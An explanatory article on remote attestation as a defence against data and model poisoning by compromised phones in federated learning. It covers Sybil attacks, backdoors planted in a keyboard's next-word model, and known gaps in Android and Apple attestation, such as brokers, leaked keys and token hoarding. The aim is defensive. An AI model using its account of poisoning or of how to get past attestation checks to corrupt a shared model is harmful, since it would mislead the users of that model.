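# Remote attestation as a defence against data poisoning by compromised devices in federated learning

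## Why does a federated learning server need to check the phones that take part?

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that stays on many devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, and a central server averages these changes to produce the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. One of their examples was a keyboard that suggests the next word. It works better if it learns from what people type, which differs a good deal from Wikipedia and other text that is easy to collect. But people type passwords and private messages, so there is good reason not to upload this data. Nobody has to label it either, since the next word a person types is the right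 answer to the prediction.

A federated learning server can't inspect the training examples and throw out bad ones, as engineers can in an ordinary training run. It receives a block of numbers from each client (a phone, or software posing as one) and mixes it into a model that then goes out to everybody. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that clients, once passive suppliers of data, can now watch the model as it develops and contribute any update they like. One response is remote attestation, a signed statement about a device's hardware and software that a distant server can check. The server can demand it before letting a phone take part.

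### One round of training

The idea of using attestation this way goes back to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which describes the system that Google then ran on Android phones. The system served about 10 million active devices a day and worked in rounds.

A phone connects to the server to offer to take part in a round only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as WiFi, which in practice mostly means at night. It reports that it is ready to work on a particular learning problem. Tens of thousands of phones may do this within one time window. The server picks a few hundred of them by simple random sampling and tells the others when to try again. Each selected phone receives the model's current parameters and a plan specifying what computation to run and on what kind of data. It trains on data from the app's "example store",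 a local database of past activity (for a keyboard, sentences the user has typed), then sends its update to the server and deletes the temporary files.

The server combines the updates as they arrive. On average, between 6% and 10% of phones drop out of a round, so the server typically invites 130% of the number it needs and ignores any that report late. If too few phones report in time, it abandons the round. Gboard, Google's keyboard, trained a next-word model of about 1.4 million parameters this way. Training took 3,000 rounds of two or three minutes each over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model's first suggestion was correct 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the older statistical model.

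For security, the step to look at is the averaging. In lightly tidied notation, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(w^k_{t+1} - w_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k}$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the lists of the model's parameters before and after round $t$. The server counts reports from $K$ phones, and $k$ labels one of them. Phone $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains on its own data and ends up with the parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, so the difference in the brackets is its update. $n_k$ is the amount of data the phone trained on, which McMahan and colleagues count in examples and the 2019 system counts in small batches of examples. A phone with more data gets more weight. If 300 phones all hold the same amount, each moves the model by 1/300 of its own update.

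The phone supplies both the update and $n_k$, and the published pseudo-code has no step in which the server checks either. Suppose 299 honest phones each report 40 batches and one dishonest phone reports 12,000. The dishonest phone then gets 12,000/23,960 of the total weight, or about half, even if it holds no data. It could get much the same result by leaving $n_k$ unchanged and multiplying its update by a large number. Researchers have proposed many averaging rules that resist such manipulation, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues reported in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that deployed applications used only the plain average.

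### What a dishonest client can do

An attacker might want keyboards everywhere to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with the word "delicious". *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and notes that even a single suggested word may change what some people think of a brand, a person or an event.

One method is data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples a client trains on while the training code runs as intended. The attacker fills the keyboard's example store with sentences about pasta from Astoria, and the phone trains on them. The attacker might type the sentences in or use malware to write them. Bonawitz and colleagues warn app developers that malware can threaten data stored on the device.

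The other method is model poisoning, where the attacker sends a forged update instead of the one honest training would produce. This is more powerful than data poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that such an attacker can ignore the prescribed training procedure and construct an update that has exactly the desired effect. The attacker can also send any update that poisoned data could produce, so a defence that worked against model poisoning would work against data poisoning too. A defence designed only for data poisoning may do nothing to stop a forged update.

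The pasta sentence is an example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. The keyboard works as well as before on all other inputs, so a test of its general accuracy will not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by either method. Some attackers just want to make the suggestions worse for everyone, which researchers call an untargeted attack.

All of this is harder when the attacker has only one phone among hundreds in a round, and that phone may not be selected again. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of data poisoning rises in direct proportion to the number of clients the attacker controls, so attacking a large system takes a lot of resources. A Sybil attack takes fewer because one party poses as many clients. An attacker targeting the keyboard could run a script on a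 rented computer that opens thousands of connections and imitates the phone's side of the protocol in each. The 2019 server chose participants at random from the clients that had checked in, so an attacker's expected share of a round would equal their share of those clients. Ten thousand fake phones alongside thirty thousand real ones would fill about a quarter of the places.

That figure bears on an objection from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who criticise academic papers on poisoning for assuming that attackers control up to 25% of all clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would need 250 million Android devices, which nobody has. This is a good argument about attackers who have to break into phones, but it depends on every client being a phone. If nothing ties a client to a physical device, an attacker may need no more than the ten thousand connections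 to fill a quarter of the places in a round.

### Why the check comes before training

When a server uses secure aggregation, it cannot inspect individual updates and discard suspicious ones, because the protocol lets it learn only the sum of the clients' updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) built the protocol from random masks in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Each pair of phones agrees on a mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts, so each update looks like noise on its own but the masks cancel in the sum. This protects privacy, since a single phone's update to a keyboard model can reveal which words its owner has typed. But the masks also hide poisoned updates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server can neither detect that a malicious update went into the sum nor find out who sent it. The server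 therefore has to check each phone before training, when the phone asks to join.

Secure aggregation does not help here on its own. The 2016 protocol protects phones against a server that tries to inspect their individual updates, and its security analysis assumes that the phones follow the rules. The survey lists secure aggregation's inability to ensure that clients send well-formed inputs as one of its limitations. In the 2019 system, secure aggregation was an optional part of the reporting step.

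### The check in Google's 2019 design

Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they ruled out requiring logins and banning accounts that misbehave, which is how most online services would deal with abuse. Anonymity is mathematically possible because the averaging formula does not use names. McMahan and colleagues had even suggested that phones could send their updates through Tor, a network that conceals where a message comes from. But if a server has no information about its clients, it cannot tell whether an update came from a phone or a script.

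Google's server checked the phone but not the person using it. It relied on Android's remote attestation mechanism, which supplies evidence that the phone and the app on it are genuine. The engineers claimed only that attestation "helps to ensure that only genuine devices and applications participate" and gives "some protection against data poisoning" through compromised devices, meaning devices whose software an attacker controls in whole or in part. They did not say how much protection, and their four-sentence passage includes no experiment and no count of refused phones. Almost the only other mention of the check is in an appendix, where a graph shows what connected phones were doing over three days. "Attesting" is one of the possible states, but so few phones were in it at any moment that it is not visible on the plot.

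The engineers wrote that content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model were a potential concern that they did not address.

The engineers were probably using the term "data poisoning" loosely to cover model poisoning as well. The work they cite for it, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, argues that model poisoning is a different and much stronger attack than poisoning the data. The difference matters to their claim because attestation is meant to expose the steps normally needed to send a forged update, which are altering the app or the system beneath it, or replacing the phone with a program. An attacker may be able to poison the data just by typing on the phone. Attestation can help against data poisoning where the attacker had to tamper with the phone's software to reach the example store, but it has no obvious way to stop sentences entered by hand.

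Bagdasaryan and colleagues were more pessimistic, arguing that once thousands of users take part, the security built into the devices cannot by itself keep every attacker out. This does not quite contradict the Google engineers, who never claimed that it could. A check that some attackers can get past may still be worth having if it makes each malicious client harder to set up. This effect should be largest against the Sybil attack, because a script on a rented computer has no genuine phone to supply the evidence. Its owner would have to buy real phones, break into them or find a way to forge the evidence. If the attacker is limited to the first two options, the objection about 250 million devices applies again.

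Google now uses a different system for Gboard, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to servers, where training happens inside trusted execution environments (parts of a processor isolated from the main operating system, so that even the server's operator cannot read the data). Attestation now lets the phone check the server, the reverse of the 2019 design. Before uploading anything, the phone verifies that the software managing the encryption keys, and the list of programs allowed to process its data, appear in a public log. That software releases the decryption keys only to approved programs. Phones in this system don't compute updates, so a compromised phone can't send a forged one, although it could presumably still upload sentences that nobody typed.

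The Android service behind the 2019 check has also been shut down. Bonawitz and colleagues mention only "Android's remote attestation mechanism" in their text, but they cite the SafetyNet Attestation API, which let an app request a verdict on the phone it was running on. According to Google's *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*, the company deprecated the service in 2022 and shut it down completely in January 2025, and apps that still call it get an error. The replacement is the Play Integrity API, which Google describes as conceptually similar.

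## What does a phone prove when it attests, and how is the proof checked?

A phone has to back its claim to be running genuine software with a signature, because a script on a rented computer could send the training server the same claim but couldn't produce the signature. Somebody then has to check that signature. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties involved. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, and its vocabulary applies to any kind of device. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide how to treat the device.

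In federated learning, the phone is the attester and the training server is the relying party. The server can also be the verifier, or it can leave that job to Google or Apple. Relying on either company saves work, but the server then has to accept the company's judgement without seeing most of the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues call one such arrangement the passport model. The phone sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents that result to the relying party, much as a traveller shows a border guard a passport but not the birth certificate used to obtain it.

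The verifier needs reference values to compare the evidence with, such as a list of approved system versions. It also needs a reason to believe that the key that signed the evidence is held in tamper-resistant hardware, normally a certificate from the manufacturer. The hardware has to resist tampering by the phone's owner as well as by outsiders, since the owner may be the attacker in a poisoning attack.

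### Android key attestation

On Android, the basic form of attestation is a certificate for a cryptographic key. The secure hardware that creates the key is either a trusted execution environment or a separate security chip, which Android calls StrongBox. The instructions from A-SIT Plus, which publishes software for checking attestations, and from Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* together give these steps:

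1. The training server sends the app a challenge, a random value that it has not used before.
2. The app passes the challenge to the secure hardware and asks it to create and attest a new pair of keys, one private and one public. The private key never leaves the hardware.
3. The hardware puts the public key, the challenge and a description of the phone into a certificate. It signs the certificate with its attestation key, a secret key that it already held.
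4. The app sends the server this certificate and the chain of further certificates that links it to a root key belonging to Google.
5. The server checks every signature in the chain, confirms that the chain starts from a root certificate that Google publishes, and looks up each certificate on Google's revocation list.
6. The server compares the challenge and the description of the phone with what it expects.

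The challenge stops an attacker from recording one good attestation and resending it every night. The server has to check the attestation itself because, as Google warns developers, a compromised phone could make its own validation code accept anything.

The root matters because a chain of valid signatures is easy to make. Phones that launched with Android versions before 7.0 may lack hardware support for attestation. On phones without it, Android produces a certificate in the same format, signed with a key that anyone can copy from Android's public source code. Since Android 8.0, manufacturers have had to install an attestation key from Google in each phone at the factory (Google, 2019). Newer phones create the key inside their secure hardware, and Google certifies it over the internet. Google scheduled these newer phones to move to a new root by April 10, 2026, so a server that never added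 the new root would refuse all of them.

Even a chain that starts from Google's root can contain a false description. Any app on a genuine phone can obtain a key at the end of a valid chain. An attacker could use this key to sign one more certificate with a false description of another phone, and every signature in the longer chain would still be valid. Google therefore says to trust only the description nearest the root, because the secure hardware did not issue any that come after it.

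The description has three parts that matter to a training server:

- The boot state records how the phone started up. In verified boot, each piece of system software checks the signature on the next piece before running it. The record includes the outcome, and whether the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) was locked. An unlocked bootloader will load a system that the manufacturer never signed.
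- The patch level gives the date of the phone's latest security updates.
- The app identity consists of the app's package name and version, and a fingerprint of the certificate with which its developer signed it.

The app identity is weaker evidence than the boot state. The secure hardware can't detect which app is calling it, so the Android system supplies the app's details and the hardware signs what it receives. An altered system could supply the real keyboard's details for any program. The server should check the boot state first and ignore the app identity if the boot state is bad.

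Google publishes a single revocation list, which servers download, to identify attestation keys it no longer trusts. The list marks a certificate as revoked or suspended and can give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Certificates used to contain the address of a revocation list, but Google found this too inflexible. Google says it usually adds leaked keys within several days of discovering them. Until a leaked key is listed, a forged attestation made with it passes every step above.

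### Play Integrity

Any Android developer can carry out these checks, but Google also offers to do most of the work through the Play Integrity API, which replaced the service used in the 2019 check. The API follows the passport model, with Google as the verifier. The app requests a token, an encrypted message containing Google's verdicts on the phone and the app, and passes it to its own server, which can ask Google to decrypt it.

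The verdict on the phone can contain three labels. For Android 13 and later, Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines them as follows:

- Basic integrity means that the check took place on a physical Android device. The bootloader may be unlocked, and the owner may have "rooted" the phone, which means taking full control of its system software.
- Device integrity means that the bootloader is locked and the phone loaded a system image from a certified manufacturer.
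- Strong integrity adds a requirement that every part of the system has had a security update in the past year.

Basic integrity is too weak a label for federated learning. Google says it can't rule out that a phone with only this label is acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android running elsewhere. If a server accepted the label, one cheap rooted phone might answer for many programs on a rented computer. This is the Sybil attack the check is supposed to make expensive. Device integrity is the lowest label that rules out a phone known to have started with altered system software.

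These definitions date from May 2025. Before then, Play Integrity used hardware-backed signals on only some phones and relied on other information from the rest. Google (2024) announced that the new verdicts would make greater use of key attestation and would be "significantly harder and more costly for attackers to bypass". This is plausible because a program that controls the system can falsify what software reports about it but can't easily extract a key from secure hardware. However, Google gave no figures for how often attackers had succeeded before. It estimated that device verdicts would change for about 0.4% of responses and that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5% because of the new rule on updates.

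As an exception to the hardware requirement, Google Play can issue a temporary device verdict based on other signals when hardware-backed ones are unavailable. It can also change a phone's verdict if it detects signs of excessive activity or a compromised key. A training server that uses Play Integrity benefits from these adjustments but cannot control them, whereas with key attestation it would set the rules itself.

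According to Google (2025), the app verdict establishes whether the server is dealing with "your unmodified binary that Google Play recognizes". An attacker would have to change that binary to build a keyboard that sends forged updates. If someone alters the training code and installs the modified app on an otherwise genuine phone, the phone can still have device integrity, but the app verdict should expose the change.

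Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* compares the two modes in which an app can request these verdicts. A classic request makes a fresh assessment and takes a few seconds. The app includes a nonce as the challenge, and the server must check that the nonce in the token is the one it sent. The server can also read a classic token without Google's help. Guidance on digital identity wallets from BMI, the German interior ministry, gives the steps: decrypt the token with one key, verify its signature with another, then compare the package name and the nonce.

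A standard request takes a few hundred milliseconds because much of the work happens in advance. The app first runs a "warm-up" of a few seconds, in which Google Play caches part of the attestation information on the phone. The app then supplies a hash of the data it is about to send, instead of a nonce. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. According to Google's *Make a standard API request*, the app's server forwards the token to Google, which decrypts and verifies it. Google Play also protects against replayed tokens.

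Google suggests classic requests for occasional, sensitive actions and standard requests for frequent ones. It advises against making a classic request and saving the result for later. Checking in for training once a night would suit the classic mode, but Google limits an app to 10,000 requests a day by default. Its own 2019 training system served about 10 million active devices a day, so a comparable project would need Google to raise its quota.

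SafetyNet, the older service, gave less detail. A sample response from Google contains a nonce, the app's package name, a fingerprint of the developer's certificate, and two true-or-false values, "basicIntegrity" and "ctsProfileMatch", which correspond roughly to today's basic and device labels. Google first planned to switch SafetyNet off on June 30, 2024, according to its *Discontinuing the SafetyNet Attestation API*, but its *SafetyNet Attestation API support ending* (2024) gave January 31, 2025 as the final date. Some accounts say May 2025, probably confusing the shutdown with the change in Play Integrity's verdicts that month.

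### Apple's App Attest

Apple's equivalent for iPhones is App Attest. An app uses it to attest a key once, then signs individual messages with that key. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes the process. The Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor, creates the key pair and keeps the private key. The app obtains a challenge from its server, and the phone sends Apple the hardware data that the Secure Enclave recorded at start-up. Apple checks this data and returns an attestation, which the app forwards to its server.

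The server confirms that the certificates in the attestation lead back to Apple's root and that the attestation answers its own challenge. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* gives the calculation for the second check:

$$N = H\big(A \,\|\, H(c)\big)$$

$c$ is the challenge, $A$ is a block of data about the app and its key, $H$ is the SHA-256 hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. The server calculates $N$ and compares it with the value in the certificate. If the challenge or the data about the app had changed, the values would differ. The server also checks the app's identifier. From iOS 27, the server can see the app's version and whether it came from the App Store or by another route, such as Apple's test programme.

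The app can then use the key to sign a message $d$ to the server, producing what Apple calls an assertion. The signature covers $H(A' \| H(d))$, where $A'$ is a shorter block of data containing the app's identifier and a counter. The counter must increase with every assertion, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. The phone generates assertions without contacting Apple.

Apple's *DeviceCheck* documentation says that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". Quinn, an Apple support engineer, was more reassuring in *Device integrity*, replying to a developer who asked how to detect jailbroken iPhones, whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions on system software. Quinn said that App Attest can attest to an app's integrity only if it believes in the integrity of the device. Both statements can be true if Apple examines the device but sometimes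 misses a compromise. A training server should follow the documentation and treat a valid attestation as good evidence about the app and weaker evidence about the operating system.

Apple also warns that a compromised device can act as a broker, passing attestation itself and generating valid attestations for modified apps on other devices. Lou, in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, asked Apple's engineers how this could work if the private key never leaves the first device. The engineer who answered agreed that a second device could not use the key to sign assertions. But the first device could presumably keep signing on the second one's behalf, and Apple does mention the risk of a compromised device serving assertions to many modified apps. Someone in the same discussion asked whether jailbreaking undermines App Attest, and got no answer.

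Apple provides a fraud metric to help developers detect brokers. It is an approximate count of the keys that one device has attested for the app over the past 30 days. A count in the hundreds is suspicious, but reinstalling the app also raises the count, and Apple advises developers to investigate high values before blocking anyone. The metric would not reveal a broker that attested one key and used it to sign for everybody, although the server could detect a single key signing an unusual number of messages.

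### A phone checks in for a round

Suppose an Android 14 phone is charging overnight. It has a locked bootloader, the manufacturer's own operating system and a keyboard from Google Play, but its last security update was 14 months ago. The training server admits phones that have device integrity, a recognised app and a matching nonce.

The phone checks in and the server sends it a nonce. The keyboard app makes a classic Play Integrity request, waits a few seconds for the token and forwards it to the server. The server decrypts the token and accepts the phone after finding its nonce, the keyboard's package name, a positive app verdict and the labels for basic and device integrity.

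A server that required strong integrity would refuse this phone because of the missing updates. The developer makes this decision, as Play Integrity only returns verdicts. If the owner had unlocked the bootloader and installed a different system, the token would contain basic integrity at most, and the example server would refuse the phone too. A script running without a phone has no token of its own to send, and if it sends one copied from a phone that checked in last week, the nonce won't match.

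The server should request the token before it chooses participants, even though checking only the few hundred clients it selects would take far fewer requests. If it checked only after selection, and a quarter of the clients that connected were scripts, about a quarter of those selected would fail. A server that invited 130% of the phones it needed, as Google's did in 2019, would be left with about 97.5% of the number it needed, and the usual dropouts would reduce this further. The scripts could not poison the model, but they could repeatedly make the server abandon rounds.

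### From the check to the update

The accepted phone trains for a few minutes and then sends its update. The token does not cover that update, which did not exist when the phone checked in, so the server needs another way to recognise the phone when it reports, such as a session key issued at check-in. Anyone who obtained the key, for example by copying it from the phone, could send a forged update from a laptop, and the server would treat it as coming from a genuine phone. If the server let phones reuse a session key for a week to reduce the number of requests, an attacker would have a week to do this.

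A server can close this gap by demanding a second proof that is bound to the update. When training ends, the app calculates

$$h = H\big(r \,\|\, n_k \,\|\, u_k\big)$$

where $r$ is an identifier for the round, $n_k$ is the amount of data the phone reports having trained on, and $u_k$ is the update exactly as the phone will send it. The app makes a standard Play Integrity request with $h$ as the request hash, and sends the token with the update. The server calculates the hash of what it receives, and accepts the update only if the result matches the hash in the token and the verdicts are good. In the classic mode the hash can go into the nonce, as Google's *Make a classic API request* suggests for requests in general. On an iPhone, the app can put $h$ and a new challenge into the message $d$ and sign an assertion.

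Neither company's instructions mention federated learning, but the mechanism works the same way whatever the request contains. An update to Gboard's next-word model, which had about 1.4 million parameters, would be about 5.6 megabytes uncompressed at four bytes per parameter, and a phone can hash that in a fraction of a second. The mechanism also works with secure aggregation, because the phone can hash the masked update that the server receives, even though the server can't see the update beneath the masks.

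With this binding, a stolen session key is no longer enough to submit a forged update. The attacker must also obtain a token for that particular update through a phone that passes the check. Changing the update on its way to the server, or raising $n_k$ to give it more weight, causes a mismatch. Binding does not stop someone who controls the app while it runs, because the app will hash a forged update just as it would a genuine one. For the same reason, it does not stop a broker. To tell a forged update from a genuine one, the server would need evidence about the training computation itself.

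Attestation can also miss a compromise that happened before the phone checked in. A nonce shows that the phone signed its evidence after the server sent the nonce, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it doesn't show when the facts in the evidence were established. The boot state describes the last time the phone started, which may be weeks ago if its owner rarely turns it off. An attacker who has since taken over the running system through a software flaw has not changed the record of how it started, so newly signed evidence can still describe the system as it was before the attack.

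Birkholz and colleagues accept that some gap will always remain, because a device can change immediately after producing its evidence. They aim only to make the evidence recent enough for the relying party to accept. A training server can shorten the gap between the evidence and the update by asking for new evidence when the update arrives. It has less influence over the gap since start-up, but it could ask for a recent patch level, which leaves an attacker fewer known flaws to exploit on a running phone.

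### What a valid proof covers

The table assumes an Android phone with device integrity and a recognised app.

| | What a valid proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The phone started a certified manufacturer's system with a locked bootloader. | Whether an attacker has taken over the system since then, or is using the phone as a broker. |
| App | Google Play recognises the installed app as the developer's unmodified version. | Whether another program is altering the app's memory while it runs. |
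| Training code | Any training code built into the recognised app is the developer's own. | Whether that code ran, and whether it followed the server's plan. |
| Data | Nothing. | Whether the training examples come from ordinary use, and whether the phone has as many as it reports. |
| Update, with proof at check-in only | Nothing. | Whether the update came from the phone that passed the check. |
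| Update, with its hash in the proof | The update that the server received matches the hash in the app's request. | Whether honest training produced the update. |

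## How can a phone prove that it is genuine without revealing whose it is?

A signature that proves a phone is genuine can also identify the phone. If every phone signed its attestations with its own permanent key, the training server would need the matching public key to check them, and could use that key to recognise the phone each time it returned. The server would not have the owner's name, but after a few months it would have a record of the nights when the phone was charging and the internet addresses it connected from. Without secure aggregation, it would also have every update the phone had sent. Anything that later linked the key to a person would link the whole record to them. A permanent key would therefore undo much of the anonymity that Bonawitz and colleagues wanted.

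Android's attestation certificates leave out the most obvious identifiers. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, every certificate has the serial number 1 and the subject "Android Keystore Key". The key it certifies can also be new each time, but the same attestation key may sign more than one certificate. The description of the phone can also help identify it, because few phones may share an unusual combination of system version, patch dates and system software hash. A separate feature can add the phone's hardware serial number, so a project that promises anonymity has to leave that feature off.

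### Who can link one check-in to the next?

A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* describes which company learns what under each mechanism. The entries in the middle column of the table follow from how each mechanism uses keys.

| Mechanism | What the training server can link | What the platform owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | Check-ins that share an attestation key, if few phones have that key. | Nothing about individual check-ins. The server only downloads the revocation list from Google. |
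| Apple's App Attest | Every message signed with the same attested key. | That the phone attested a key for this app. |
| Play Integrity | Little from the verdict, which consists of coarse labels. | Each request, with information about the phone and the Play account. |

A-SIT Plus also lists assertions among the events Apple learns about. This seems to be a mistake, since the phone generates them without contacting Apple. An app could stop the server from linking assertions by attesting a new key every night. Apple would then count about 30 keys in 30 days, well short of the hundreds it treats as suspicious, but it would learn each night that the phone was using the app.

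With Play Integrity, Google and the training server's operator both see the nonce, so they could match every check-in to a phone by comparing records. In Google's own 2019 system, Google ran both the training server and the attestation service, so this would not have required two companies to cooperate.

Whatever the mechanism, a phone that connects from the same home IP address every night is easy to recognise, even if it uses a new key each time. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, warn that a server can divide clients by IP address unless they connect through a service that hides it, such as Tor. Everything below assumes that the phone uses such a service, or that the operator deletes IP addresses and people trust it to do so.

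### One key for 100,000 phones

Android first addressed this by giving many phones the same attestation key. Manufacturers had to install each key on a batch of at least 100,000 devices, so a valid signature showed only that the phone belonged to the batch. If one phone in a hundred took part in training on a given night, the server would see about a thousand phones using each key. The server could use the patch level and any visible address to narrow that group, perhaps to one phone.

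Someone who extracts a shared key from one phone can pose as any number of phones in the batch. The signatures don't show which phone leaked the key, so Google can only revoke it for the whole batch, and the phones of at least 99,999 innocent owners then fail attestation. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* lists digital car keys and SafetyNet among the services that depend on attestation, which these owners would lose. A federated learning project would also lose their contributions. A larger batch hides each phone better, but revoking its key makes more phones fail attestation, which may tempt Google to leave a leaked key in use for longer.

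### Certificates that expire

Google's replacement for batch keys is remote key provisioning, which was optional in Android 12 and became mandatory in Android 13. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) explains how it works. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google, but the private key never leaves the phone. When the phone first connects to the internet, it generates a supply of attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, signing the request with its permanent private key. Google checks the signature and returns the certificates. The phone repeats this when it runs out of keys or when the certificates expire, which generally takes no more than two months.

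This largely solves the revocation problem. Google can stop issuing certificates to phones with known compromised software and resume once the owners install a fix. A leaked attestation key affects only one phone and soon expires.

Google has divided its servers so that the one that identifies a phone by its permanent key has no access to the attestation keys Google certifies for it. Bires concludes that Google cannot trace an attestation key back to a phone. That conclusion depends on how Google runs its servers, which outsiders have no obvious way to check. Each app also gets a different attestation key, so a bank and a keyboard developer can't compare keys to find customers they have in common.

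The training server, however, may be able to link more check-ins than it could before. A batch key identified a phone only as one of 100,000. A remotely provisioned key belongs to one phone, so if the keyboard keeps using that key until the certificate expires, the server can link up to two months of nightly check-ins. The new system protects people better against Google and against apps that pool their records, but less well against a single app's server. A developer could prevent this linking by having a different organisation check the certificate.

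### Group signatures

Direct anonymous attestation makes the signatures themselves unlinkable, so nobody can tell whether two of them came from the same phone. It uses a form of group signature, which any member of a group can produce and anyone can check against one public key for the whole group. Each phone holds its own secret number in secure hardware and obtains a credential for it from an issuer. To attest, the phone signs the server's challenge and proves that it holds a secret with a valid credential, without revealing either. Many group signature schemes let a manager identify the signer, but direct anonymous attestation doesn't, so even the issuer can't trace a signature.

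Each phone has a different secret but is as well hidden as it would be with a batch key. If somebody publishes a secret extracted from one phone, servers can test signatures against it and reject only that phone. If a thief keeps the secret private, servers can't single out the thief's signatures, because they are as anonymous as everyone else's. Android's existing attestation mechanism can't give a training server these properties because its certificates use ordinary signatures.

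### A blind-signed token, from request to redemption

Privacy Pass, a set of protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), reaches a similar result by separating the party that checks a phone from the party that admits it. A checker examines the phone's attestation. (Privacy Pass calls the checker the "attester", the word that Birkholz and colleagues use for the phone.) For each phone that passes, an issuer signs a token with a blind signature, which means the issuer cannot read the token it signs. The training server accepts the token without seeing the attestation.

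Celi, Davidson and colleagues, in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, specify the messages, and Denis, Jacobs and Wood, in *RSA Blind Signatures*, give the arithmetic. The issuer has a public key, consisting of the numbers $n$ and $e$, and a private key $d$. A phone obtains and spends a token as follows:

1. The training server sends the phone a challenge that names the issuer it trusts.
2. The phone picks a random 32-byte nonce. It joins the nonce to a hash of the challenge and an identifier for the issuer's key, then encodes the result as a number $m$.
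3. The phone picks a random number $r$ and calculates $z = m r^e \bmod n$, which hides $m$.
4. The phone proves to the checker that it is genuine, and sends $z$ to the issuer, usually through the checker.
5. The issuer signs $z$ by calculating $z^d \bmod n$, which equals $m^d r \bmod n$ because raising $r^e$ to the power $d$ gives back $r$.
6. The phone removes $r$, leaving $s = m^d \bmod n$. This is an ordinary signature on $m$.
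7. The phone sends the training server $s$ and the nonce, hash and identifier behind $m$. The server checks the signature with the issuer's public key, and confirms that the hash matches its challenge and that nobody has already spent the token.

An example with small numbers shows why this hides the phone's identity. Let $n = 33$, $e = 3$, $d = 7$, $m = 5$ and $r = 2$. The phone sends the issuer $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer returns $7^7$, which is 28 modulo 33. To remove $r$, the phone multiplies by 17, because $2 \times 17 = 34$ is 1 modulo 33, and gets 14. The server calculates $14^3 = 2744$, which is 5 modulo 33. This equals $m$, so the signature is valid.

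The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the server saw 5 and 14. If they shared these numbers, they would find that a token with $m = 4$ and $r = 10$ would also have produced 7, as would every other $m$ that has no factor in common with 33, each with its own $r$. Since the phone chose $r$ at random, 7 is equally likely to have come from any of these tokens. Real keys are 2,048 bits long, which makes it infeasible to work out $d$ from the public key, but the hiding works the same way. Play Integrity's nonce gives no such protection, since Google and the server both see it.

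The blinding protects only the numbers, so a phone could still be identified in other ways. An issuer could give each phone a different public key and recognise the phone later by the key that verifies its token. Davidson and colleagues therefore want clients to check that they are all receiving the same key. Timing can also identify a phone. If a phone requests a token at 2:14 and a phone uses one two seconds later, they are probably the same phone. Phones can avoid this by collecting tokens in advance and using them on another night. Davidson and colleagues require some such separation, in time or through a relay, when one company acts as checker, issuer and server, as a company such as Google would when training a model for its own app on its own platform.

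A phone that collects tokens early can't bind them to an update it hasn't computed yet. The server could put the update's hash in the challenge, but the phone would then have to fetch the token right then, and the timing might identify the phone.

The only information in a basic token is which issuer signed it, according to the IETF's draft extension *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026). One issuer is enough to show that an app is in an app store, but showing the app's version takes a separate issuer for each version. The draft would let tokens carry such details openly, though each detail divides the phones into smaller groups. For federated learning, a yes or no may be enough if the issuer checks the phone's boot state and patches against the server's policy before signing.

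If an attacker finds a way past the checker, the server can't tell the bad tokens from the good ones. Davidson and colleagues say the server can't trust any of that issuer's tokens until somebody fixes the fault. This resembles the batch-key problem, except that phones can collect new tokens afterwards.

### One phone or a thousand?

A server that can't link visits can't tell one phone returning a thousand times from a thousand phones. This weakens the defence against Sybil attacks, where attestation should help most. In the earlier example, an attacker needed ten thousand fake clients to fill a quarter of the places in a round. With unlimited unlinkable tokens, ten genuine phones could collect a thousand each and pass them to scripts on a rented computer. Every token would be valid and would pass the server's check for reuse. Davidson and colleagues call this a hoarding attack.

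One answer is to limit each phone to one token a night, which the checker may be able to do because it sees the phone's attestation and so might recognise the phone. The training server still learns nothing about individual phones, but the checker has to keep a record of them, which moves the privacy risk to the checker. The tokens also need to expire, or a phone could save up 90 nights' worth and use them all in one round. The issuer can make them expire by changing its key every night. Each token would then hide its phone only among the phones served that night, but this reduces privacy little in a project with millions of participants.

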